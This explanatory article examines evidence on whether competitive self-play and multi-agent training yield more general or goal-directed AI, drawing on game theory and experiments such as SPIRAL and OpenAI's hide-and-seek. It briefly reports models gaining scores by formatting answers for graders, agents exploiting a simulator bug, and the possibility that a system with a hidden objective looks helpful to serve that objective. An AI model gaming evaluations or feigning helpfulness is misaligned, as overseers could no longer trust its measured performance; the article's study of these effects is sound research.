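# Does competitive multi-agent training produce more general and more agentic AI systems?

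## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

In competitive multi-agent training, several learning programs act in the same environment, and one program's success comes at another's expense. The best-known systems trained this way play games. TD-Gammon learned backgammon in the early 1990s by self-play, meaning it played against copies of itself, and AlphaZero later learned chess, shogi and Go the same way. Some researchers have concluded from these results that competition between learners is a route to general intelligence, because each learner faces harder problems as its rivals keep improving.

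Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made one of the strongest versions of this claim in an email of 12 June 2017 to Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and another colleague, which OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with Musk. Under the heading "Self play as a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), he called self-play "magical". He argued that when agents share an environment, however clever or stupid they are, each faces opponents of its own level and can beat them only by outsmarting them. Children find each other's company challenging, and so would a group of superintelligences. The "solution" to self-play is therefore to become more intelligent "without bound". He also argued that self-play produces "something out of nothing", because a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy. A month later he forecast that, once there was enough computing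 power, researchers would find the algorithm for AGI within two to four years of experiments in "a competitive multiagent simulation".

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), which Sutskever co-wrote, made a milder version of the claim. It argued that competing agents can develop behaviour far more complex than their environment, and that opponents of similar strength provide a "perfect curriculum".

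Two years later, four DeepMind researchers developed the idea into a theory in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). They start with a solitaire version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. Once a learner discovers that the solution is to line the edge, it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The researchers define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. By that definition, a lone learner's intelligence is limited by its environments, which people have to build by hand. The researchers call this bottleneck the "problem problem". They propose that evolution escaped it because each species' innovations change the environment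 to which other species must adapt. An autocurriculum is the resulting sequence of challenges, which the learners generate themselves.

This manifesto (the word is in its subtitle) is more guarded than the email. Its hypothesis is that multi-agent systems *sometimes* behave this way. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, learners can cycle through the same strategies, relearning ones they had dropped, and learners that forget old strategies can do the same in richer games. Leibo and colleagues answer "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula will generate enough diversity to solve the problem problem. Arms races occur throughout animal evolution, but only humans have kept building on earlier innovations, and the paper's explanation is our long cultural memory. The theory also doesn't require competition. A community that wants to stop its members from overgrazing a common pasture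 faces a sequence of new problems too, because once it hires watchmen, it needs someone to watch them.

Sutskever has since retreated from the strong claim. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-play in its old form was "too narrow", though good for negotiation, conflict, certain social skills and strategizing. It had been attractive because it needed computing power but no data. He thought it was now being used in related set-ups, such as one where a model earns its reward by finding mistakes in another's work. But others still make the strong claim. *MARSHAL* (2025), which presents a system for training language models on two-player strategy games, describes self-play as a "scalable paradigm" for training agents in general.

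### How the training works

One of the games Bansal and colleagues built is sumo wrestling. Two simulated bodies, such as four-legged "ants", each try to knock the other over or push it out of a round arena.

They learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The score is the reward: here +1000 for a win, −1000 for a loss, and −1000 to both for a draw. The policy is the rule, in this case a neural network, that turns what a wrestler observes (its joint angles, the opponent's position, the distance to the edge) into its next movement. Training adjusts the network so that movements which led to a high total reward become more likely. The total discounts the future:

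return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below one. With the value in these experiments, 0.995, a win 200 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

In self-play the opponents are current or past versions of the learner. In a racing game from the same paper, when agents always met the newest version of their opponent, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against random older versions worked much better. The researchers hope that many such matches will produce an autocurriculum. Once the rival has learned to shove, standing upright is no longer enough, so the wrestler has to learn to brace or duck, and the rival then needs something better than a shove.

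"Something out of nothing" overstates even this case. Wrestlers that cannot stand will almost never win by chance, so for roughly the first 10–15% of training the researchers also gave them a hand-designed reward for basic motor skills such as standing and moving, which they gradually reduced to zero.

Population-based training runs many learners at once and replaces the weak ones with altered copies of the strong ones. The learners don't have to interact. For example, fifty robots could each practise walking alone while the software copies the settings of the best walkers. But Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same term for training against a population of different policies, so a reader can't tell from the term alone whether the learners competed with each other. League training does involve opponents. Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes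 main agents that play against themselves and a pool of earlier versions, and "exploiter" agents that train specifically to beat the main agents.

Coevolution is the corresponding process in natural or simulated evolution, in which the fitness of one population depends on another that is also evolving. For example, when prey become faster, slower predators go hungry.

### Strength, generality and goal-directedness

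Arguments for competitive training often conflate three achievements. A system can be strong at the game it trained on. It can be general, meaning that it performs well on many kinds of unfamiliar tasks. And it can be goal-directed, meaning that the best explanation of its behaviour is that it steers towards some outcome across varied circumstances. People who call a system "more agentic" usually mean that it is more goal-directed and better able to keep going over long tasks.

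AlphaZero's chess player is highly skilled without being general or agentic. It reached superhuman strength through self-play, and its sacrifices for positional advantage have influenced how professionals play. Yet the trained network can only take in a chess position and return chess moves. DeepMind's training method was fairly general, since it also worked for shogi and Go, but each game required a separately trained network.

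Goal-directedness is slightly harder to judge, because the program does work towards checkmate from almost any position. But it only ever encounters chess positions, and it makes no plans beyond the current game.

Sometimes strength does not even extend to the rest of the same game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that ranked first on the online strategy game's public one-on-one ladder over a two-month deployment. Generals.io also has team and free-for-all modes, which the researchers left for future work. Striking behaviour inside a game, such as the box forts built by OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, is likewise evidence only of strength at that game until someone tests the agents elsewhere.

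A language model can also be general without being very goal-directed. It may answer questions in fifty subjects but lose track of its goal halfway through a long task. Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), object that safety researchers have often equated goal-directedness with the propensity to achieve a goal, which confuses it with ability. They instead measure how far a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. Success at a task also doesn't show which goal, if any, produced it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with some other objective may look competent and helpful because looking that way serves its objective. These distinctions matter particularly for safety, because the AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument about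 the dangers of multi-agent training depends on goal-directedness.

### The comparisons that would test it

The claim is that learners gain more from each other than they would from some other kind of training, so any test of it depends on which alternative is used for comparison. Researchers have used four main comparisons, which differ greatly in what they can establish.

| Comparison | What a win for competitive training shows | What it leaves open |
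|---|---|---|
| The same model, untrained | Training changed something | Whether opponents, or even correct rewards, had anything to do with it |
| Training against a fixed opponent | An opponent that improves taught more than this one, which stayed put | Whether a better fixed opponent would have won; whether the learner needed an opponent at all |
| Imitation of expert play | Playing added something to copying | Whether the gain came from rivalry or from trial and error as such |
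| Single-agent training with equal compute and equally varied tasks | Opponents added something that these solo tasks did not | Whether other solo tasks would have done better |

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran the first three in *SPIRAL*. They trained language models by self-play on zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss: noughts and crosses, a very small poker game and a simple negotiation game. They then tested the models on mathematics and general reasoning. The average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% across eight benchmarks.

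That result is less impressive than it looks, because an untrained model is very easy to beat. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, to a related mathematics model. Correct rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 test by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the ensuing debate, the gains from random rewards mostly failed to appear in the Llama and OLMo2 model families and largely vanished on a newer test. It is still an open question why random rewards helped. One proposed explanation is that the training algorithm amplifies habits the model already had. Another is that the model had already seen the test, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a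 Llama model. A third is the strength of the starting model.

Liu and colleagues have a partial reply, since training against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse in their experiments. Their Llama model had already been instruction-tuned and gained only 2.0 points, which may also be relevant.

A model can score higher without answering better. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using multiple-choice tests from other fields. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points when standard programs extracted the answers, but 4.0 points when answers were accepted wherever the model stated them. Overall, 82% of the measured gain came from the trained models learning to write the answer in the box that the programs read. The effect almost disappeared in a 32-billion-parameter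 pair with a different training recipe, so the 82% figure can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. None of Lyu's models were trained by self-play, but the problem could arise in any study that extracts answers from generated text. *SPIRAL* contains a hint of something similar. Across six games against a Gemini model, the untrained base model won 18.7% and the self-play model won 59.5%, but the instruction-tuned version won 57.6% without the game training.

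Training against a fixed opponent is a more informative test, because the game and the reward stay the same and the main difference is whether the opponent improves. Liu and colleagues found that models trained against fixed opponents improved at first and then levelled off. One went from winning none of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite to winning 62.5%, which they interpreted as the model learning to exploit an opponent that didn't change.

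He, Li and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three hidden-role games, such as Werewolf, and tested it on three others. The untrained model won 38.6% of the unfamiliar games, or 42.8% when given a written strategy guide. A model trained to imitate winning play won 39.7%. Reinforcement learning against a fixed and much stronger opponent, Gemma-3-27B, raised the win rate to 54.4%. Self-play reached 42.8% before breaking down near the ninetieth training step, when the model produced text that ran on to the length limit.

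The gap of nearly twelve points somewhat overstates the advantage of training against a fixed opponent. The test matches were against Gemma, the same model the fixed-opponent learner had trained against, while the self-play learner had never played it. The fixed-opponent learner also controlled a single player alongside frozen teammates, whereas the self-play learner controlled both teams. A learner that controlled one whole team against Gemma, which is a closer comparison with self-play, levelled off near 47%. The 54.4% figure came from the best checkpoint of the main run, and a repeat run was at 38.1% after the same number of steps. Still, self-play had no advantage here, and the two studies together suggest that results depend heavily on how strong the fixed opponent is and how well the researchers have stabilised self-play. Liu and colleagues' own models stopped reasoning until the researchers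 gave each role in each game a separate baseline for its rewards.

Imitation tests whether exposure to games alone would have produced the gains. In *SPIRAL*, the small model scored 39.7% after copying 25,000 games from a stronger model, which gave it a little over half of the gain from self-play. The 8-billion-parameter model got about two thirds of the gain this way (46.1%, against 39.5% untrained and 49.6% with self-play). Much of the benefit therefore came without the learner competing. The rest is hard to attribute to competition, because the two methods differ in more than the presence of an opponent. He and colleagues note that earlier work found that reinforcement learning generalizes better than imitation to new variants of a task. That difference could produce the same gap without an opponent.

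This is why the single-agent baseline is the most important comparison. The baseline system should start from the same model, use the same learning algorithm and amount of computation, and practise on tasks as varied as the competitive system's and, ideally, as well matched to its current level. Liu and colleagues don't report such a baseline among their main results, although they cite a system called ViGaL, in which a model that practised visual games by itself also got better at mathematics.

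A comparison can mislead when the baseline differs in more than the lack of competition. In OpenAI's 2017 post *Competitive Self Play*, an agent trained at sumo wrestling stayed upright in simulated wind it had not encountered in training, while agents trained only to walk fell over immediately. But the sumo agent had been shoved throughout its training, so practice at being pushed, rather than competition itself, may explain the result. The obvious control is an agent trained alone to stay upright under random pushes, and the post doesn't mention one.

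Even a well-matched baseline has limits. Somebody has to choose the solo tasks, and both defenders and opponents of competition can always argue that the choice was unfair to their side. Equal computation also hides unequal human labour, which is what Leibo and colleagues care about most. If solo training kept pace with self-play only after engineers had built a thousand environments by hand, the claim that competition produces more capable systems would fail, but the claim that it produces capable systems with less human labour would survive.

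All four comparisons can also test goal-directedness if researchers replace benchmark scores with measures of how much of its ability each system applies to a goal, and whether it keeps doing so when circumstances change.

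## Why might a learning opponent teach more than a fixed task?

The idea that opponents of similar strength provide a "perfect curriculum" has a sound statistical basis, but the same argument supports well-chosen solo tasks almost as much.

### Why even matches are informative

If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and the agent wins with probability p, then the variance of the result is p(1 − p). Variance measures how much results differ from game to game.

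| Probability of winning | p(1 − p) | Chance that eight games all end the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 85% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | under 1% |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 85% |

The last column shows why variance matters. Many learning algorithms play a batch of games and judge the moves in each game by comparing its result with the batch average. If all eight games are wins, or all eight are losses, every result equals the average and the algorithm learns nothing from them. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) makes the same point about language models practising on questions, where a question that the model always or never gets right contributes nothing to training.

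An agent therefore stops learning from a fixed opponent once it can reliably beat it. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains this with the Elo model from chess, in which the probability of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference between two players' ratings. The slope of that curve is proportional to p(1 − p), the variance of a win-or-lose result when p is the probability of winning. On the usual chess scale, gaining 100 points raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 64% against a former equal, but only from 98% to 98.9% against a much weaker opponent. In self-play the opponent's rating rises with the agent's, so their games stay on the steep part of the curve. The language models in *SPIRAL* also levelled off against fixed opponents, but more than a third of one model's games still ended without a win, so vanishing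 variance can't be the whole explanation there.

The argument depends on win-or-lose scoring. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if the score is the difference between two ratings, the choice of opponent doesn't change the solution. For example, a runner who is trying to win by as many seconds as possible can train against anyone, or against a stopwatch.

How much an even match helps also depends on the algorithm. Some popular methods divide each result's distance from the average by the batch's standard deviation. *Actor-Curator* (2026) shows that the typical size of the learning signal is then 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 for an even match and 0.28 at p = 0.02 or 0.98. This reduces the even match's advantage from a factor of about thirteen to less than four. A strong signal also doesn't guarantee fast learning. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025)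 notes that its result about variance does not prove that progress peaks at p = 0.5, although a target of 50% worked best in its experiments. Results can also vary when there is nothing to learn, as when two people bet on coin tosses.

None of this requires an opponent. The three studies of language models use the argument to choose questions, and *No Regrets* (2024) uses it to choose which levels an agent should practise. In that paper, p is the chance of a success to learn from, 1 − p is the room left for improvement, and their product is the expected improvement. A teacher who kept finding problems that a lone learner solved half the time would provide the same benefit. With self-play, though, nobody has to write the problems or measure their difficulty.

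*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) compares different opponents directly. A 7-billion-parameter language model played six games, including Connect Four and Liar's Dice, against itself, against random moves and against search programs of increasing strength. The researchers then trained it on the recorded games. Self-play produced the strongest player, as the argument predicts, but the results against the random opponent fit the argument less well. The untrained model won only 57% of those matches, so they were almost as even as self-play (p(1 − p) was about 0.246, against 0.25), yet the model learned less from them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to variety, since self-play yielded the most moves to learn from and the best balance of good and bad ones. When they resampled the games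 against the weakest search program to match self-play on both measures, the results got worse. The copy that the model played against wasn't learning, so the experiment tests only the value of an equal opponent.

### A moving target

In a two-player zero-sum game, let J(π, μ) be the first player's average total reward when it follows policy π and its opponent follows policy μ. The opponent's average reward is −J(π, μ). The first player's objective is therefore

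max over π of (min over μ of J(π, μ))

The agent should find the policy whose worst-case result is best. The opponent has the same objective with the roles reversed. When both have succeeded, neither can gain by changing only its own policy, and the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance from this goal by exploitability, which is how much a worst-case opponent would win on average if it played each side half the time.

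The simplest form of self-play approaches the objective indirectly, because each training step improves the policy only against a copy of its current version. The updated policy then becomes the opponent, so the problem is different at the next step.

The opponent is part of the learner's environment, so the environment changes as the opponent learns. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the same strategy can therefore get different results at different times, a property called non-stationarity. For example, the same shove might win 70% of sumo bouts early in training and 40% once the rival can brace. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) points out that many standard algorithms are no longer guaranteed to converge under these conditions. So the changing opponent that produces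 an autocurriculum can also stop the learner from improving.

### Going round in circles

Suppose an agent that plays rock-paper-scissors always learns the move that beats its latest version. It starts with rock, learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the previous one in every game, but these wins don't show overall improvement, because the fourth version is identical to the first, and an opponent who knows which version is playing can beat it every time.

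Agents that can mix their moves can still get caught in cycles. According to Rudolph and colleagues, standard learning algorithms in such games generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) found cycles when agents learned repeated rock-paper-scissors by playing the latest versions of themselves, but not when they played versions drawn from their entire history.

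In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player makes the best reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and break ties the same way. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. The runs get longer because a longer history takes more rounds to outweigh.

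| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average gain per round for the best reply to this mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0022 |

The individual moves keep cycling, but their average approaches the equilibrium, in which each move is played one third of the time. The latest version alone would still be easy to beat, so a developer who wanted an unexploitable player would have to keep every version and pick one at random for each game.

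Robinson proved in 1951 that this averaging works in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, but it can be extremely slow. In rock-paper-scissors, a tenfold reduction in the last column takes a hundred times as many rounds. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that this rate would hold in general, and Wang disproved it with a ten-move game. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then proved that there is no worst rate of this type. For every whole number k of 2 or more, they construct a game in which the gap shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/k), where t is the number of rounds. In their 76-move game, k is 8, and a tenfold reduction takes a hundred million times as many rounds. They designed these games to be difficult, but the result means that a guarantee of eventual convergence is of little use by itself.

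Training against past versions also wastes time on opponents that have become too easy. Bansal and colleagues compared four groups of sumo wrestlers, each trained against a different range of past versions. Humanoid wrestlers trained only against the latest version won 25% of their matches against the other groups. Those trained against the entire history won 35%, and those trained against the more recent half won 63%. For the four-legged ants, the entire history worked best, with 50% wins. The researchers suggest that an untrained ant is still a decent opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps. We would expect this difference between ants and humanoids from the p(1 − p) argument.

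### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues combined these schemes into one general algorithm, called policy-space response oracles. For a two-player game it works as follows.

1. Keep a pool of policies for each player, starting with one that moves at random.
2. Play the two pools against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture, which specifies how often the next learner will face each opponent.
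4. Freeze the pools and train a new policy against opponents drawn from the mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the pool and repeat.

Because the opponents in step 4 are frozen, the learner has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a stationary environment. The mixture chosen in step 3 determines which method results. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent produces the endless cycle in rock-paper-scissors. Equal weights produce fictitious play. The Nash equilibrium of the table produces double oracle, an older algorithm that solves rock-paper-scissors almost immediately. If the pool starts with rock, the first addition is paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is to play only paper, so the next addition is scissors. The equilibrium of all three is to play each one a third of the time, and no reply can beat that.

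The process rarely ends so neatly in larger games. In the worst case, the pool must contain every strategy in the game, and adding each one takes a full training run. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, used a league with the same broad approach.

Games with cycles may not always need this machinery. Rudolph and colleagues carried out more than 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, such as a version of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's marks. Methods based on fictitious play and double oracle did not outperform ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play when the ordinary algorithms had suitable settings. The researchers suspect that agents in earlier comparisons had too little incentive to keep their play unpredictable. All five games are small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly, so the result may not extend to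 much larger games such as StarCraft.

### How many opponents does a game need?

Balduzzi and colleagues describe a game by a function φ(v, w), which is positive when agent v tends to beat agent w. They prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part each agent has a rating f, and

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

so an agent that beats its latest self has also improved against everyone else. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses to others. Self-play makes steady progress if the transitive part dominates, and can go round in circles if the cyclic part does.

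One of their test cases was Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas, and the player with more coins in an area wins it. A 5-0-5 split beats 4-4-2, which beats 6-3-1, which beats 5-0-5. With the same training budget, self-play did worst of four methods. The best was a form of policy-space response oracles in which each agent trained against opponents it already beat or tied, which kept a variety of specialists in the pool. This result counts against the view that even matches are always best.

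The comparison was slightly unfair to self-play because it set one final agent against whole populations. When the researchers counted every agent produced during self-play, self-play still came last in a related game, but in Blotto it slightly outperformed two of the three alternatives. Some of the benefit of a population therefore comes from keeping old agents.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the two parts combine in the shape of a spinning top in games that people actually play. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow because there are few ways to play almost perfectly, and the bottom is narrow because it is also difficult to lose to everybody. The middle is wide because it contains many strategies that work against some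 opponents and fail against others.

If that is right, an agent needs the most opponents at middling skill. Against a pool with only two or three styles, a newcomer can win by finding a specific counter to each, without becoming stronger overall. But if the pool covers all the styles at that level, a newcomer that beats every member must be at a higher level. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a version of this. Stronger agents have fewer styles to cover, so a smaller pool is enough. An agent that begins by imitating experts may skip the middling levels, where styles are most numerous.

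"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" takes its evidence from nine games, most of them represented by a sample of about 1,000 programs of varied strength. A simulation of training started with a pool of the weakest programs and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest program that could beat the pool on average. Small pools got stuck in cycles, but pools above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost every case. The simulation only selected from existing programs, so it supports the paper's geometric argument more than it supports any particular way of training neural networks. The paper also proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but nobody would play the strategies in the proof. In them, the players use their stones to signal their identities, and then win or lose according to a prearranged table.

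*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) provides some independent support from human play. It found the spinning-top shape in more than a billion online games, and that players tended to make less progress at ratings where cycles were more common. But not every game has this shape. In Blotto, the number of styles keeps growing with skill, and in the disc game, a continuous relative of rock-paper-scissors, no pool size prevented cycling. Czarnecki and colleagues also note that the same principle could justify training a lone agent in diverse environments, so their theory supports variety in training but doesn't show that it has to come from rivals.

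### Limits of the theory

Sutskever's claim that self-play demands intelligence "without bound" is false for any game a learner can master completely. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so neither has anything left to improve. Results in rock-paper-scissors remain unpredictable, but every move does equally well against an opponent who chooses among the three with equal probability. Chess and Go also limit how good a player can become, but that limit is so distant that the pressure to improve could last for a very long time.

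Progress can also stop well before perfection. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, studied a language model that generates and solves its own coding tasks. They argue that such systems often plateau because they produce more data but not more learnable information. One of their remedies is to bring in new material from outside, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-play gets "something out of nothing".

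A learner can reach an equilibrium without understanding the whole game. Balduzzi and colleagues imagine adding a rule that lets either player force a tie. A learner could then reach equilibrium by forcing a tie every time, without discovering any of the game's other strategies. The convergence guarantee also applies only to zero-sum games and a few other special classes. Wang notes that fictitious play can fail to converge when the players' interests partly overlap, as they do in most negotiations.

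Finally, these theorems are about payoffs within one game and have no implications for skill at anything else. For example, noughts and crosses is mathematically equivalent to a game in which two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the winner is the first to hold three that add up to 15. A network that plays perfectly on the grid has found a strategy optimal in both games, but it can't play the number game unless someone translates the numbers into squares.

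## Do skills learned against opponents carry over to other tasks?

Transfer means doing better at one task because of training on another. Competitive training can make systems more general only if it produces transfer. A network that has mastered noughts and crosses but can't play the equivalent number game, for example, has failed to transfer what it learned.

The most famous self-play programs provide little evidence of transfer. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon around a neural network that estimated each side's chance of winning from a given backgammon position. The program learned by playing against itself, moving each estimate closer to the one it made a turn later, and eventually played about as well as the best humans. AlphaZero combined a much larger network with a search through possible moves, but it needed a separate network for each of its three games. The Go network started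 from random settings, so it could not use anything the chess network had learned.

Simulated bodies are better suited to testing transfer, because the same legs can wrestle, walk or stand in a gale.

### Wrestlers, kickers and wind

Sumo was one of four contests that Bansal and colleagues built. In the others, two agents raced past each other to opposite goals, a runner tried to get past a blocker, and a kicker took penalties against a goalkeeper. Blockers learned to raise an arm, and runners eventually learned to duck. One wrestler learned to step aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged. Kickers learned to dart left and right near the ball, apparently to fool the goalkeeper.

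The researchers wrote no reward for ducking or feinting, but they did reward some other specific behaviors. The goalkeeper got 500 extra points for touching the ball during a successful save and another 500 for still standing at the end, because these bonuses made its defending look more realistic.

The skills were also fragile. When the ball always started in the same place, the kicker learned to kick it only from there. When the researchers fully randomised the starting positions from the start of training, the kicker didn't learn to kick at all, so they had to increase the randomness gradually. Agents that trained for a long time against one opponent did well against it but badly against opponents from other training runs. Later attacks exposed the same weakness in superhuman Go programs. Training three policies against one another made the humanoid wrestlers more robust but made little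 difference to the four-legged ones.

The only test outside the contests used simulated wind. According to OpenAI's post, agents trained to walk fell over immediately, but the paper's measurements are less dramatic. Each trial lasted at most 500 steps, with a gust every 50 steps, starting at step 50.

| Force of each gust | Average steps before the wrestler fell | Average steps before the walker fell |
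|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The wrestler did better at every wind strength, but its lead over the walker shrank from 193 steps to 28. Even in the strongest wind, the walker lasted an average of 45 steps after the first gust.

The wrestler may have done better because it was used to being shoved, or because of its early rewards. Before the contest reward took over, it earned points for staying upright and close to the centre of the ring, which is nearly the same task as standing in the wind. The walker earned points for moving forward as well as staying upright. The researchers compared only one wrestler with one walker, so luck in training could also explain some of the gap.

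### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's next major experiment of this kind gave the agents objects to use and included a proper set of transfer tests. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of one to three hiders against teams of one to three seekers. The teams played in a simulated area with randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps.

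Each game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. On every step after that, each hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area loses 10 points. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

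All the agents used copies of the same network, which learned by self-play. Six strategies appeared in turn.

| Strategy | What the agents did | Total games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders fled and seekers pursued them | Early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders pushed boxes together or against walls, and locked them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers dragged a ramp to the fort and jumped in | About 100 million |
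| Ramp defence | Hiders took the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders locked all the boxes before building | Later still |

This is probably the clearest autocurriculum in the literature, since each strategy after the first counters the one before it. The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last strategy. Box surfing was possible only because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grab it and move with it. Baker and colleagues list such exploits among the behaviours that future environments should prevent.

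In a variant of the game run in the same simulator, the seekers had to collect food and the hiders had to protect it. The hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

Baker and colleagues' experiments suggest that the strategies depended on the environment as well as on competition, so their claim that the strategies were "solely a result of the autocurriculum induced by multi-agent competition" seems too strong. All six strategies appeared when the walls and starting positions were random, even with one agent on each side and seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, only four appeared. With no walls and one agent per side, only two appeared, and in some of these runs the hiders ran away, using boxes as movable shields.

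The amount of computation also mattered. In the experiments on scale, the default setting used batches of 64,000 short chunks of play and took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. (The paper's description of the main run implies about 110 million games.) Training still worked with batches of 32,000 but never converged with 16,000 or 8,000. During training, a second network estimated future rewards from the full state of the game. When this network had only the agents' own observations, the agents did not reach ramp defence with the same computing budget. So competition gave the agents a reason to keep adapting, but they kept discovering new strategies only when the researchers also supplied enough variety and computing power.

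### Five tests without an opponent

Baker and colleagues then gave the agents five tasks to do alone. They compared three starting points: a network trained on hide-and-seek, a network with random settings, and a network trained to explore with a curiosity reward. This reward was 0.1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent had been in a similar situation, so it fell from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth.

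| Task | What the agent had to do | How hide-and-seek training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked, using ramps to cross between rooms | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
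| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide behind walls and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as random settings, but slightly slower to learn |

The researchers describe the differences as "not drastic". Shelter construction is the most revealing result because the task most resembles building a fort. The hide-and-seek agents had learned to shut themselves in with boxes over hundreds of millions of games, but this didn't help them enclose a cylinder.

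In an appendix, the researchers repeated the tests with networks saved at each of the six stages. On the two construction tasks, the network from the first stage, when agents could only run and chase, did about as well as the later ones. So learning to use tools in the game had no clear benefit for using the same tools outside it. In object counting, the first-stage network did much better than all the others, and the ability disappeared as training continued.

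The results on lock and return are the best evidence for competition. Scores rose at every stage, and the final network did 20% better than the first. We'd expect this if each round of the arms race improved the agents' memory and navigation. But the later networks had also spent far longer moving around rooms full of boxes, and the same amount of solo practice might have had the same effect.

Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks' skills were too entangled to reuse. On this view, the agents did better on some tasks because of features they had learned, such as ways of representing where things are, but the other tasks required them to reuse whole skills. That would explain why agents that had learned to build forts were no better at building shelters. It would also mean that the agents learned more from hide-and-seek about perceiving their world than about acting in it.

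The tests were also quite close to the original game. They had the same kinds of objects, the same controls and the same observation format, so an agent did not have to learn what a box was or how to grab one. We might therefore have expected larger gains. The agents did cope fairly well without further training when the researchers added extra hiders, ramps or boxes to hide-and-seek, but they were still playing the same game.

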